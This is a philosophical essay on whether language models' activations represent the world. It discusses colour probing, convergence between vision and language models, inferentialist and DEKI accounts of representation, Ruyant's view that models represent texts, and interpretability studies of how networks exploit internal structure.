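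It was also hardly better than the result of a much simpler method. FastText, a static word embedding, scored 0.23, while BERT's average layer scored only 0.19. Even counting the words within three places of each colour term gave a score of 0.17. Abdou and colleagues write that BERT encodes the colour space markedly better than simple statistics do. BERT's advantage is a little clearer in their linear probes, but this conclusion still seems too strong. The effect of model size fits their conclusion best, since the smallest BERT model they tested scored only 0.08.

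Most of the agreement came from broad clusters. In both tables, violet's nearest neighbours included purple, lavender, pink and orange, and its furthest included olive and grey. The order within clusters didn't match consistently. Violet and orange are far apart in wavelength, so here the activations resemble how colours look to people, not the physics of light. The same activations would get a different score if the target were the spectrum.

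Later work found that the match depends heavily on which colour names are used. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected almost a million user-invented colour names, such as "mysterious skyscape", from a website. BERT, RoBERTa and T5 matched colour space poorly, and the match worsened as the names became more subjective. Yet the same models did surprisingly well at choosing comparatives, for example "darker" to compare "rotten meat red" with "ripe red pepper". *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) notes that GPT-4 also captures human similarity judgements about colour, sound and touch well. A poor match between distances therefore doesn't show that a model lacks information about colour.

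The same three researchers tested newer models on colour, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which also compares two tables of similarities and runs from 0 to 1. With everyday English descriptions, the match with CIELAB peaked early in the network and fell by about 80% by the last layer. The match peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", and at 0.07 to 0.10 for others, such as "dull teal". In samples of 122 descriptions, Llama, Mistral and Qwen matched CIELAB best at layer 0. This layer contains the fixed token vectors, before the network has processed any context, so its success is close to that of a static word embedding.

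Different languages matched one another better than they matched CIELAB. At layer 0, the average score between languages ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across models. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learned a geometry that is partly shared across languages but reflects how languages name colours rather than how people perceive them. But a linear probe could tell warm colours from cool ones in Mistral with 96.7% accuracy. Whether the network resembles the colour space depends on whether we care about the warm-cool division or the whole pattern of distances.

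### Do networks converge on one picture of reality?

Unlike the colour studies, which compared networks with a target, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) mainly compared networks with each other in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the reality that produces them.

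In the main experiment, vision models processed images from Wikipedia, and language models processed the captions. For each item, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's activations and the ten nearest in the language model's, then counted how many the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. With about a thousand items, unrelated networks would share 0.1 neighbours on average, so the agreement is far above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open which of these facts matters more.

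They also explain why convergence might happen. Imagine a world of separate events, each of which appears in every medium in its own distinct form, with nothing lost. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. Ideally, such a network arranges its vectors so that the similarity of observations *a* and *b* (the inner product of their vectors) equals, up to a constant,

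log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))].

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If images and descriptions lose no information about events, the images of two events occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues illustrated this by computing a layout of colours from their co-occurrence in small photographs. The layout roughly matched both CIELAB and the one from language models.

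Real images and texts don't satisfy the assumption. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they found that more detailed captions brought vision and language models closer to each other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but considers the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. The statistics match across media because the argument assumes a perfect correspondence between them. The statistical structure of reality also isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

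Some of the evidence for convergence was also an effect of model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that measures such as CKA give higher scores to wider networks even when the activations are unrelated. Depth raises scores too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and with more pairs a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, reran the whole comparison each time, and counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled data rarely exceeded.

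After this correction, the correlation between the language models' ability and their CKA scores, which compare overall patterns of distances, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As models improve, their representations therefore become more alike in which items are close together, but not steadily more alike in how far apart items are.

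Even this agreement is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the share of common neighbours falls as the collection of items grows. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours differ from it in finer ways. On broad classes, vision and language models agree almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but they agree less well on the order of items within a class. On this account, the score measures "translation between two differently organized maps".

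Landau and Keren use Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to argue that even perfect alignment wouldn't determine what the networks represent. Suppose a network's state occurs in response to dogs and also to horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and be wrong about the horses, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and always be right. The correlations are the same in both cases. Finding a second network with a matching state doesn't help, because that state may respond to the same mixture. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

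The similarity between vision and language models is weaker than a shared representation of the world, but it still needs an explanation, and the world is probably part of it. A photograph of a beach and its caption have little in common except the beach and the people who photographed and described it. The similarity is therefore some evidence of a causal link between the activations and things outside the network. But it doesn't show whether the activations are about beaches, about what photographers choose to show, or about how people write captions.

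Agreement between networks also does not measure accuracy, whereas comparing a network's representation of colour with CIELAB does. If two networks both wrongly place Berlin east of Warsaw, correcting one would make them less alike.

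## Inference and interpretation as tests of representation

Comparing activations with colours or cities can show how accurate a representation is, but only if we already know what the activations represent. Other accounts start from how people use representations, which is to learn about one thing by reasoning about another. Philosophers who hold these accounts think this surrogative reasoning is at least part of what makes something a representation.

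### Reasoning with a model

R. I. G. Hughes described three steps in scientific modelling in 1997, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A model denotes its target, standing for it as a name stands for its bearer. Scientists carry out a demonstration on the model, such as solving its equations, and then interpret the result as a claim about the target. Someone could do the same with a network by taking the activations for "Lisbon" to stand for Lisbon, multiplying them by a probe's weights, and reading the result as a latitude. Hughes offered the steps as a useful way to examine models, not as a definition, and said little about how interpretation works.

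Suárez (2004), in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, made inference a condition of representation. *A* represents *B* only if the "representational force" of *A* points towards *B*, meaning that *A* leads competent and informed users to consider *B*. *A* must also allow these users to draw specific inferences about *B*. An inference isn't specific if any arbitrary sign for *B* would support it equally well. The salt shaker that stands for Madagascar fails the second condition.

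These two conditions avoid several problems with defining representation by structure or likeness. Reasoning from *A* to *B* has a direction, as representation does. Its conclusions can be false, so activations that wrongly place Berlin east of Warsaw can still represent the two cities. Suárez also allows representational force to point towards something that doesn't exist, such as the ether.

Gabriele Contessa objected that Suárez does not explain how a model supports any inferences at all. Suárez offers his conditions only as necessary ones and declines to look for anything deeper. In *Deflationary representation, inference, and practice*, he compares this attitude to theories on which there is no more to truth than the platitudes that govern our use of the word "true". That may be reasonable for a road map, which everyone agrees is a representation, but it is much less helpful for a language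 model's activations, because people disagree about whether they are representations.

Contessa's own account explains where the inferences come from. The user takes each selected object in the model to denote exactly one selected object in the target. The user also matches properties and relations, for example by taking "has a larger weighted sum" to denote "is further north". Anyone who adopts such an interpretation can turn facts about the model into claims about the target. Contessa holds that adopting one is necessary and sufficient for this kind of representation, but this condition is very easy to meet. If a researcher took Lisbon's activations to denote Tokyo and Tokyo's to denote Lima, the activations would still represent those cities, though badly.

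### Five tests of a justified inference

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, add a requirement of justification. On their definition, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed independently:

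d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy*

As mathematics, the equations describe two quantities that rise and fall in cycles, with *y* following *x*. Both stay constant if *x* = *γ*/*δ* and *y* = *α*/*β*. Nothing about animals follows from this. To draw a conclusion about lynxes and rabbits in nineteenth-century Canada, ecologists have to meet five conditions:

- Relevance: the conclusion answers a question that the inquiry is about.
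- Characterisation: the ecologists have interpreted the parts of the model appropriately, for example *x* as the number of rabbits and *βxy* as the rate at which lynxes eat them.
- Measurement: reliable measurements of the target supply the model's values. Here the data came from the Hudson's Bay Company's records of pelts.
- Derivation: the result follows from the model, given this interpretation and these values.
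- No defeaters: no fact refutes the conclusion or undermines the step from the model to the target.

The Canadian case had a problem with the last item on the list. The rabbit data sometimes fitted the predator equation better than the prey equation, which would imply that the rabbits were eating the lynxes.

The same tests apply to a probe. Suppose a geographer has the coordinates of forty cities, has lost those of ten others, and wants to use a language model's activations to work out where the ten are. The geographer interprets a weighted sum of activations as latitude, sets the weights using surveyors' measurements of the forty known cities, and derives a latitude for each of the other ten. Evidence that such probes fail on cities left out of the fitting would be a defeater.

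Requiring justification handles Newman's problem better than requiring structure alone. If a probe fits fifty cities perfectly only because it has thousands of adjustable weights, that fit does not justify any conclusion about a fifty-first city.

Khalifa and colleagues also hold that someone who says "These activations represent the cities' positions" endorses a set of inferences from the activations to the cities. Similarly, if Ana says that it is raining and Ben replies "That's true", Ben endorses Ana's statement without adding a new fact about the weather. On this view, there is no further relation of representation for philosophers to discover. Scientists have to establish the five points that justify the inferences, but nobody has to draw them, since premises can justify a conclusion that no one has reached.

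### Is denotation smuggled in?

Khalifa and colleagues want to explain representation without assuming that the model already denotes its target. Critics suspect that their explanation assumes this anyway, because it is hard to see how a pair of equations could be relevant to Canadian rabbits unless the equations already stood for them. Khalifa and colleagues reply that characterisation links *x* to the phrase "rabbit population", not to any rabbits. The phrase does refer to rabbits, but every account of scientific models assumes that words refer.

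Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, objects that the interpretation gives us only an imaginary population. The prey in the equations die only when predators eat them, and their number need not be a whole number. No real rabbits are like this, so something else has to connect the imaginary population to a real one. Until we know which real population that is, we can't say how the model is idealised or which facts would count as defeaters.

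Sartori also argues that the definition gives each model far too many targets. A hammer supports justified inferences about the hand that holds it, the nails it hits and the society that made it, but it doesn't represent all of these. Similarly, a network's activations for "Paris" may allow a researcher to infer where Paris is, how often its name appears in the training texts, and what sort of people write about it. The test of relevance doesn't help, because a researcher can ask any of these questions. So the definition doesn't determine whether the activations represent the city or the texts.

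In other cases the definition is too strict. Cosmologists proposed the steady-state model in 1948 to explain the expansion of the universe without a Big Bang, and developed it for almost twenty years without knowing whether its predictions were right. The detection of the cosmic microwave background in 1964 contradicted it, but Sartori points out that it is still a model of the universe. Khalifa and colleagues allow for poor representations, but they conclude that a model doesn't represent its target at all if facts defeat every relevant inference. A network that had misplaced every city would then have no representation of geography, though we might want to say that it had a very poor one.

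The reply about language seems adequate for ecologists, who can say which rabbits they mean. It is less adequate for a claim about what activations represent for the network itself, because part of what we are trying to find out is whether the words the network processes refer to anything for it.

### DEKI and the probe

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen make denotation an explicit part of their DEKI account, which is named after its four elements: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. In a short book on scientific representation, they present it as an alternative to both resemblance and inferentialism.

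One of their examples is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of tanks and pipes that economists used as a model of an economy. The pipes become a model only under an interpretation, which pairs the flow of water with the flow of money and fixes how much money a litre stands for. Even then, the machine isn't a model of any particular country. It represents a target only if it meets four further conditions:

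1. The model denotes the target.
2. The model exemplifies certain properties, which means that it both has them and refers to them. A paint sample exemplifies its colour. It may also be rectangular, but it doesn't exemplify that.
3. A key translates these properties into others that may be true of the target. On the map of the London Underground, the key matches colours with lines.
4. The model imputes at least one of the translated properties to the target. The imputation may be wrong.

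Sartori illustrates the key with Volterra's work on fish in the Adriatic. In the equations, anything that kills both species always raises the proportion of prey. Real fish populations are less regular, so a sensible key turns this result into the weaker claim that fishing makes the proportion of prey more liable to rise.

Consider now a linear probe that reads the latitude and longitude of cities from their names' activations at one layer.

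In the experiment, the activations for "Paris" denote the French capital because the researcher's table pairs them with its coordinates. If the table paired them with the coordinates of Paris, Texas, the same activations would denote the Texas town, although nothing in the network would be different. Another possible explanation is that the activations denote the French capital because they were caused by the word "Paris", which people use to refer to it. This makes the activations' denotation depend on the word's, and we would still need to explain how the activations acquire it from the word.

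The trained probe could be either the interpretation or the key. It is an interpretation because it works like the rule about litres and money, assigning a latitude to each value of a weighted sum. But it also resembles a map projection, which Sartori counts as a key, because it converts positions in one space into positions in another. The choice matters because a key only translates properties that a model already exemplifies. Calling the probe a key therefore assumes that the activations were a map before anyone trained the probe, which the experiment was supposed to test. It is safer to treat the probe as the interpretation, and then choose a key based on how well the probe performs. If the probe is usually wrong by up to 500 kilometres, the key should turn "at this point" into "within 500 kilometres of this point". If the probe tends to place remote cities too close to the average, the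 key should move them back out.

Exemplification also comes from the researcher. The activations have many properties, including the length of each vector, and the researcher singles out latitude by training a probe to find it. The closest equivalent inside the network would be later layers that respond to the weighted sum for latitude and ignore most other properties. An intervention can test whether later layers do this, but it wouldn't be exemplification in the original sense, which requires the model to refer to the property.

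Imputation requires someone to claim that Paris is at the coordinates the probe outputs. Researchers rarely make this claim, because they already know where Paris is and use this knowledge to grade the probe. They publish claims about the network instead. So an ordinary probing experiment doesn't really meet DEKI's last condition when the cities are the target, although the geographer with the lost coordinates does. The network might be said to impute a location to Paris when it outputs "Paris is in northern France", but only if this text counts as a claim about Paris.

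Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have objected that DEKI can't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Frigg and Nguyen separate two kinds of correctness. A conclusion is derivationally correct if the user has read the model properly, and factually correct if the target really has the property. Evidence for factual correctness has to come from outside the model. In our example, a mistake in the multiplication would be a derivational error, and we could find a factual error by checking an atlas. This distinction seems right to me because it allows a network's map to be wrong and still count as a map.

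### A map that only the researcher can read

The geographer's project meets Suárez's two conditions, Contessa's definition, the five tests and DEKI. None of these requires the network to use the information. Even if erasing the two directions the probe reads left every output of the network unchanged, the geographer's conclusions about the ten lost cities would be just as well justified. Similarly, a forester can infer past droughts from narrow tree rings, although the tree does not use its rings as a record of rainfall.

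In the fruit-grid experiment, a researcher could work out which fruits were neighbours just as well without demonstrations as with them, but the models used the grid less without them. An inferential criterion therefore does not distinguish the two cases, although this difference in use led Lepori and colleagues to call some representations inert.

The network's later layers are not plausible candidates for the user. Suárez requires users to be competent and informed, and Khalifa and colleagues' five tests are achievements of a scientific community. If we dropped these requirements and counted any computation that leads from activations to a correct answer as an inference, almost every network that works would qualify.

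Kieval (2026) raises a similar worry about scientists who apply generic deep networks with few theoretical constraints. Accounts that require a substantive relation between model and target fail here because nobody has done the interpretive work that would establish one. Deflationary accounts such as Suárez's do better, but they risk making surrogative inference trivial. Kieval suggests building theory into the network's architecture as an indirect form of characterisation. Ordinary language models have no geography built in, and a probe provides a characterisation only afterwards and only for the person who trained it.

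### Ruyant's argument that language models represent texts

If these accounts mainly concern representation for people, we can at least ask what language models represent for their users. Quentin Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, answers that the models represent a class of appropriate texts, not the world.

Ruyant sorts theories of representation by what they think determines the target. On content views, similarity or shared structure determines it, though most also bring in something else, such as a user. On intention views, the user's intentions are enough. On norm views, the target depends on norms of appropriate use, which a model's makers, institutions or established practice can set. Ruyant prefers norm views because they allow for misuse. If a tourist tries to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon, an intention view seems to imply that the map has become one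 of Brussels. On a norm view, it is still a map of Lisbon, and the tourist is misusing it.

The obvious target for a content view is the structure of natural language. Ruyant accepts that there is some evidence that models represent it. Christopher Manning and colleagues found that distances between word vectors in BERT match distances in the syntax trees that linguists draw. But users also rely on a lot of non-linguistic information, such as the fact that astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006, and developers add their own aims when they train a model to be a helpful assistant. Ruyant concludes that the whole network resembles, at best, an assortment of rules, facts and habits.

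Users can't simply postulate a similarity either, because they couldn't say what the similarity is. Engineers who use a hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay know that its flows should match those in the bay. Nobody can give a comparable account of a language model's billions of parameters. Sullivan (2022) argues that a lack of evidence linking a model to its target, rather than the model's complexity itself, limits understanding. Probing could supply some of that evidence, but most chatbot users have never heard of it.

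Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, are more optimistic. They argue that language models can be good scientific models of language if they capture its modal structure, roughly the pattern of what is possible and probable in it, even if they don't reveal the mechanisms behind it. This is compatible with Ruyant's main conclusion, because linguists can establish a practice of using these networks to study language while almost everyone else uses them for other purposes.

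Ruyant then turns from the network's internal structure to its inputs and outputs. Given the input "Venus is a", the output "planet" might stand for a kind of astronomical object or for the English word "planet". Ruyant gives three reasons to prefer the word, which concern tokens, training data and the makers' descriptions. He adds that makers decide which texts are appropriate when they filter the training data and use human feedback. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the model helps the user imagine how an appropriate conversation would go. Such a text can become real when a person adopts it, for example by sending an email that a model drafted. Ruyant also infers that false statements aren't a defect in a language model, because its function isn't to track the truth.

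### Tokens, training data and names

The argument from tokens is that many of them are only parts of words, as when some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". Parts of words don't stand for parts of things in the world, so Ruyant concludes that tokens stand for words and pieces of words. But letters don't stand for parts of things either, and an astronomer can still use them to write a sentence about Venus. A system can process units that are smaller than the ones that represent things. Language models also combine information from several tokens, so even a name that spans three of them can have a single vector that a probe can read.

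The argument from training data is more serious. Ruyant says that we naturally take a network trained on molecular data to represent molecules, so we should take a network trained on texts to represent something linguistic. He adds that developers who wanted a model of the world would have used data about the world. But molecular data often consist of strings of characters in which letters stand for atoms. We still take the network to represent molecules, because chemists use the strings to describe molecules. People also use texts to describe the world, though far less consistently, since texts include novels, jokes and lies. This inconsistency is a good reason to be cautious about what a network has learned from text, but it doesn't show that the network can represent only text. Ruyant allows that the idea of latent information about the world makes sense on a similarity view. He also leaves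 aside models trained on images and speech.

Ruyant's remaining argument is that makers call their products language models, not world models. But they also call them assistants and agents and sell them as sources of answers, which he regards as encouraging misuse. He needs an independent reason to accept one of these descriptions and reject the others, and the main one he offers is how the models are designed and trained. The name therefore adds very little to the argument from training data.

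### Training for accuracy and deployment as agents

On a norm view, the verdict can change when the norms do. Training with human feedback is one way in which makers set norms, and Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe how it works. People compare responses to a prompt *x*. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* a higher score than the other response *y<sub>l</sub>*, by minimising

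*L*(*θ*) = −E[ln *σ*(*r<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*))].

Here *r<sub>θ</sub>* is the score, *σ* converts the difference between two scores into a probability, and E is the average over comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The only information about the world in the formula is the raters' preferences, so truth matters only if raters recognise and prefer it. Arai and Tsugawa therefore propose a consensus theory of truth for language models and argue that they generate meaning without representing an external world.

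This fits training that depends entirely on raters' opinions. But developers also use tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass tests, and they reward correct answers to factual questions. When they do this and people use the model to look things up, accuracy becomes part of the norm, so a false answer is a defect by the developers' own standard.

Ruyant could reply that the target is still a class of texts, but now the class of accurate ones, since he already lists factual constraints among those that define appropriateness. But this reply would apply equally to an almanac. Its editors decide which entries are appropriate and allow only correct ones, yet the almanac represents the tides, not the class of correct almanac entries. The argument holds even though raters and answer keys are sometimes wrong, because an almanac copied from a faulty table still represents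 the tides, though inaccurately.

The outputs are harder to treat as fictions when a language model is deployed as an agent. When a person sends a drafted email, we can say they have turned an imagined text into a real one. But when an agent issues a command to delete a file and the computer runs it, the file is deleted without anyone having adopted the text. Ruyant treats such uses as misuse because he considers language models fundamentally untrustworthy for them. On his own account, though, institutions and established practice can make a use appropriate. He does say that norms should respond to how well a model serves its purpose, so unreliability would be a reason not to accept the use of agents. But that reason would not apply to agents that were reliable enough, whereas the arguments from tokens and training data were supposed to hold however well the system worked.

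Ruyant extends his conclusion to AlphaGo, which he regards as a model of Go games, not an agent that plays Go. This is hard to accept, because AlphaGo's moves were governed by the same norm as any player's. Its developers first trained it on human games, but then rewarded it for winning games against versions of itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five.

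Ruyant's conclusion therefore seems right when someone uses a model to write dialogue for a novel, but wrong when a company has trained the same model for accuracy and people rely on it for facts. Neither verdict settles whether the network contains a world model. A company could change the permitted uses of its model without altering its weights. The outputs might then represent something new to the people who read them, but the activations and their effects on the rest of the network would stay the same.

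## Representation without a user: structure that the network exploits

No one reads an animal's internal map, so philosophers of mind look at what the rest of the brain does with it. We can likewise ask whether a neural network's later layers use a structural correspondence, and whether the network succeeds because of it.

### How a rat uses a map

As Williams explains, each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong excitatory connections, so they tend to fire together. If we pair each cell with its spot, the connections between the cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings.

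Several models of route planning propose that the brain uses this structural correspondence, which would set it apart from a mere correspondence. In these models, the place cells can be active while the rat stays where it is, and the brain finds a short route to a goal by treating strong connections between cells as short distances between places. If the connections linked cells for spots on opposite sides of a wall, the rat would plan a route through the wall. The match between the connections and the place therefore helps explain how the rat reaches its food.

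The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls a structural correspondence like this one exploited, meaning that the system uses it in a way that explains its success at a task. Exploitation gives the representation a direction without an interpreter, because the rat's brain uses the cells to deal with the maze, and nothing does the reverse. The requirement also rules out most of the targets that Newman's construction allows. We could match four place cells with four coins in a pocket, but the coins would not help explain how the rat finds food.

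### Two conditions on exploitation

Williams draws on Shea to divide exploitation into two conditions, causal sensitivity and success relevance.

Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the internal relation that is supposed to represent something. Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in colour happen to match some pattern in the environment. These differences would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Similarly, if the distances between a network's city vectors are supposed to represent distances on the ground, something in the network has to respond to the distances between the vectors. It isn't enough that changing the activations for "Lisbon" changes the output.

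Success relevance requires the system to do well at its task because its internal structure matches this particular target. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to these internal distances, their match with the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

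Other accounts have similar requirements, but not all of them require structure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out Harding's two criteria from 2023: activations must carry information about some property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. A single unit that switches on whenever the door in a story is unlocked could meet both. By contrast, Yildirim and Paul, in *From task structures to world models* (2023), define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of things in the real world and contributes to successful behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, interpret the second part of this definition as exploitation, which makes the definition very close to Williams's account.

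The same relation among activations has to be both a structural match and causally effective, and surveys of the evidence can obscure this. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy five conditions on representation, including these two. But their evidence for causal efficacy comes mostly from studies of Othello, grammar and factual recall, while their evidence for a structural match comes from studies of colours and directions. These studies don't show that any one relation meets both conditions.

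Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1, along with a few examples of how to describe where the 1 was. After seeing examples of only northerly and easterly positions, GPT-3 could describe southerly and westerly ones. It also coped with rotated grids, where the ordinary meanings of the words would have misled it. This suggests that success at the task depends on relations between directions. But the evidence comes from GPT-3's answers, which do not show which activations were responsible.

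### From countries to capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked inside the network for the step that leads from a country to its capital. Their prompts gave one solved example, such as France and Paris, and then asked for the capital of another country, such as Poland. After every layer, they applied the operation that normally turns the final vector into a prediction, to see which word ranked highest. In GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, the top-ranked word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at layer 19.

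The change came from a component of layer 19 that adds a vector, *o*, to the network's running total. Merullo and colleagues copied *o* and gave the network a meaningless text that repeated the words "table mug free China". The text had nothing to do with capitals, and its natural continuation was "China". But when the researchers replaced the outputs of this kind of component in layers 18 to 23 with *o*, the network's top prediction became "Beijing".

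The intervention often had a much weaker effect than this. For world capitals, it raised the right city from about tenth place to about third on average, and put it first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect, compared with 20% for the capitals of US states. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the network had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals, especially countries that rarely appeared in its training texts. Sometimes the intervention produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

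One vector can lead from many countries to their capitals only if each country stands in roughly the same relation to its capital in activation space. When the method works, the network's answer depends on that relation, which is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Williams speculates that the network might work out the step from France to Paris and then take the same step from Poland. The experiment does not establish this, because the researchers copied a vector that the network had already produced and did not trace where it came from.

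The result is also narrow. In GPT-J, a larger network, the intervention had weaker effects on capitals. GPT2-Medium did not use the mechanism for relations that aren't one-to-one, such as a country's official language, or when the prompt already contained the answer. A structure can therefore contribute to one task but not to another with the same answer.

None of this shows whether the network exploits a match with political geography or with the way people write about it. The same kind of vector arithmetic works for static word embeddings, and fails for similar relations. The failures for rarely mentioned countries do not settle the question either, because a network that had learned about the world from text would also have learned least about those countries.

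### Counting the characters in a line

A more complete example comes from a task whose target is clearly a property of the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, each line can hold 50 characters and the current line has used 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which won't fit, so the correct next token is a line break. If the next word is "tin" instead, it fits and the line continues.

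People can see when a line is running out of room, but the network receives only tokens, without their lengths. It therefore has to keep track of the number of characters used so far on the line and the width of earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the network's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie in order along a curve that twists through six dimensions, which account for 95% of the variance. A linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.985), even though the network does not store the count along a straight line. The researchers had started with such probes and made little progress. They also found ten features, or directions in the activations, each active over a limited range of counts. They compare these features to place cells on a straight track.

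The network uses the curve when it compares the number of characters used in a line with the line's width. The current token encodes the first count, and the previous line break encodes the second. The network compares them with attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer (the standard architecture for language models). An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and an earlier token's vector by another, then takes the dot product of the results. The larger the dot product, the more the head draws on the earlier token.

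A simplified version in two dimensions shows why a curve helps. Suppose that the network places a count of *i* on a circle at angle *ai*, and a width of *k* on the same circle at angle *ak*. If the head rotates the first point by *ad*, the dot product of the two points is

cos(*a*(*k* − *i* − *d*)).

This is largest when *k* − *i* = *d*, meaning that exactly *d* characters remain. If the network stored each quantity as a single number, their product would grow with both and would not peak near the end of the line.

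The real network does something very similar. Before the head's matrices act on them, the directions for counts and widths are weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the directions for a count and a slightly larger width are almost perfectly aligned. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this, each with a different offset. One of these heads alone cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but their combined output can.

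In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a relation between vehicles can represent a relation between things only if some operation in the system acts on the relation between the vehicles. This is a general reason to look at attention, which takes two vectors and computes how they are related. In Mallory's view, older recurrent networks, which compress their input into a single hidden state, had no equivalent operation.

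Mallory distinguishes this structural representation from analogue structure, in which the vehicles have an order or layout that mirrors the target but no computation uses it. For example, a network could arrange its counts along a curve without ever comparing two of them. A network that has attention doesn't necessarily use a given layout, because each head responds to some directions and ignores others. When Gurnee and colleagues chose a random head from the same layer, its matrices produced almost no alignment between counts and widths.

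Line breaking also meets the condition of success relevance. Replacing the activations for a count of 42 with the average activations for other counts changed whether the network broke the line. Erasing the six dimensions had a large effect only on predictions where the next token was a line break. Breaking lines correctly depends on the right count, so the match between the curve and the actual number of characters explains why the network succeeds.

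The network can also get the count wrong. In files that record code changes, the marker "@@" indicates a point where it may make sense to restart the count. Gurnee and colleagues inserted this marker into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break now attended to the marker as well, and the network no longer predicted the line break, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The natural interpretation is that the marker made the network misrepresent how much of the line it had used.

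The study is good evidence that a language model can exploit a structural correspondence with something outside it, but it isn't evidence that the model does so for cities or colours. The number of characters in a line directly affects the next token, so training rewards a network for tracking that number. The location of Warsaw affects the next token only through what people write about Warsaw.

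### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that this difference is decisive. Their thought experiment, which Williams recounts, concerns two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to one of the islanders itself. Its messages seem sensible, including those about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the word with one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means.

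Their argument was about understanding language, but a similar argument applies to internal states. If only text ever goes into or comes out of a network, its activations would seem to be about text. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, also argues that language models are models of the texts they learned from, although mainly because transformers support only limited kinds of computation.

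One reply is that contact with a thing can be indirect. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they learned about it from others. A network trained on human writing is a further link in this chain of testimony. They add that the form of a text often reflects the world it describes, as when "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists events in the order they happened.

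Williams notes a difficulty with relying on such chains. Activations may correlate with the word "coconut", but people often write about coconuts that are absent or imaginary, so the word correlates poorly with the presence of a coconut. This is less of a problem for stable facts, such as which city is a country's capital, because people can write accurately about Warsaw without being there.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also challenge the intuition behind the octopus with a thought experiment. Suppose that implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and that a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its data would include many views of coconuts and the movements people make to open them. But it would still learn only from recordings of other people's contact with the world. If the lack of direct contact prevents a text model from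 representing the world, it seems to prevent this network from doing so too. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

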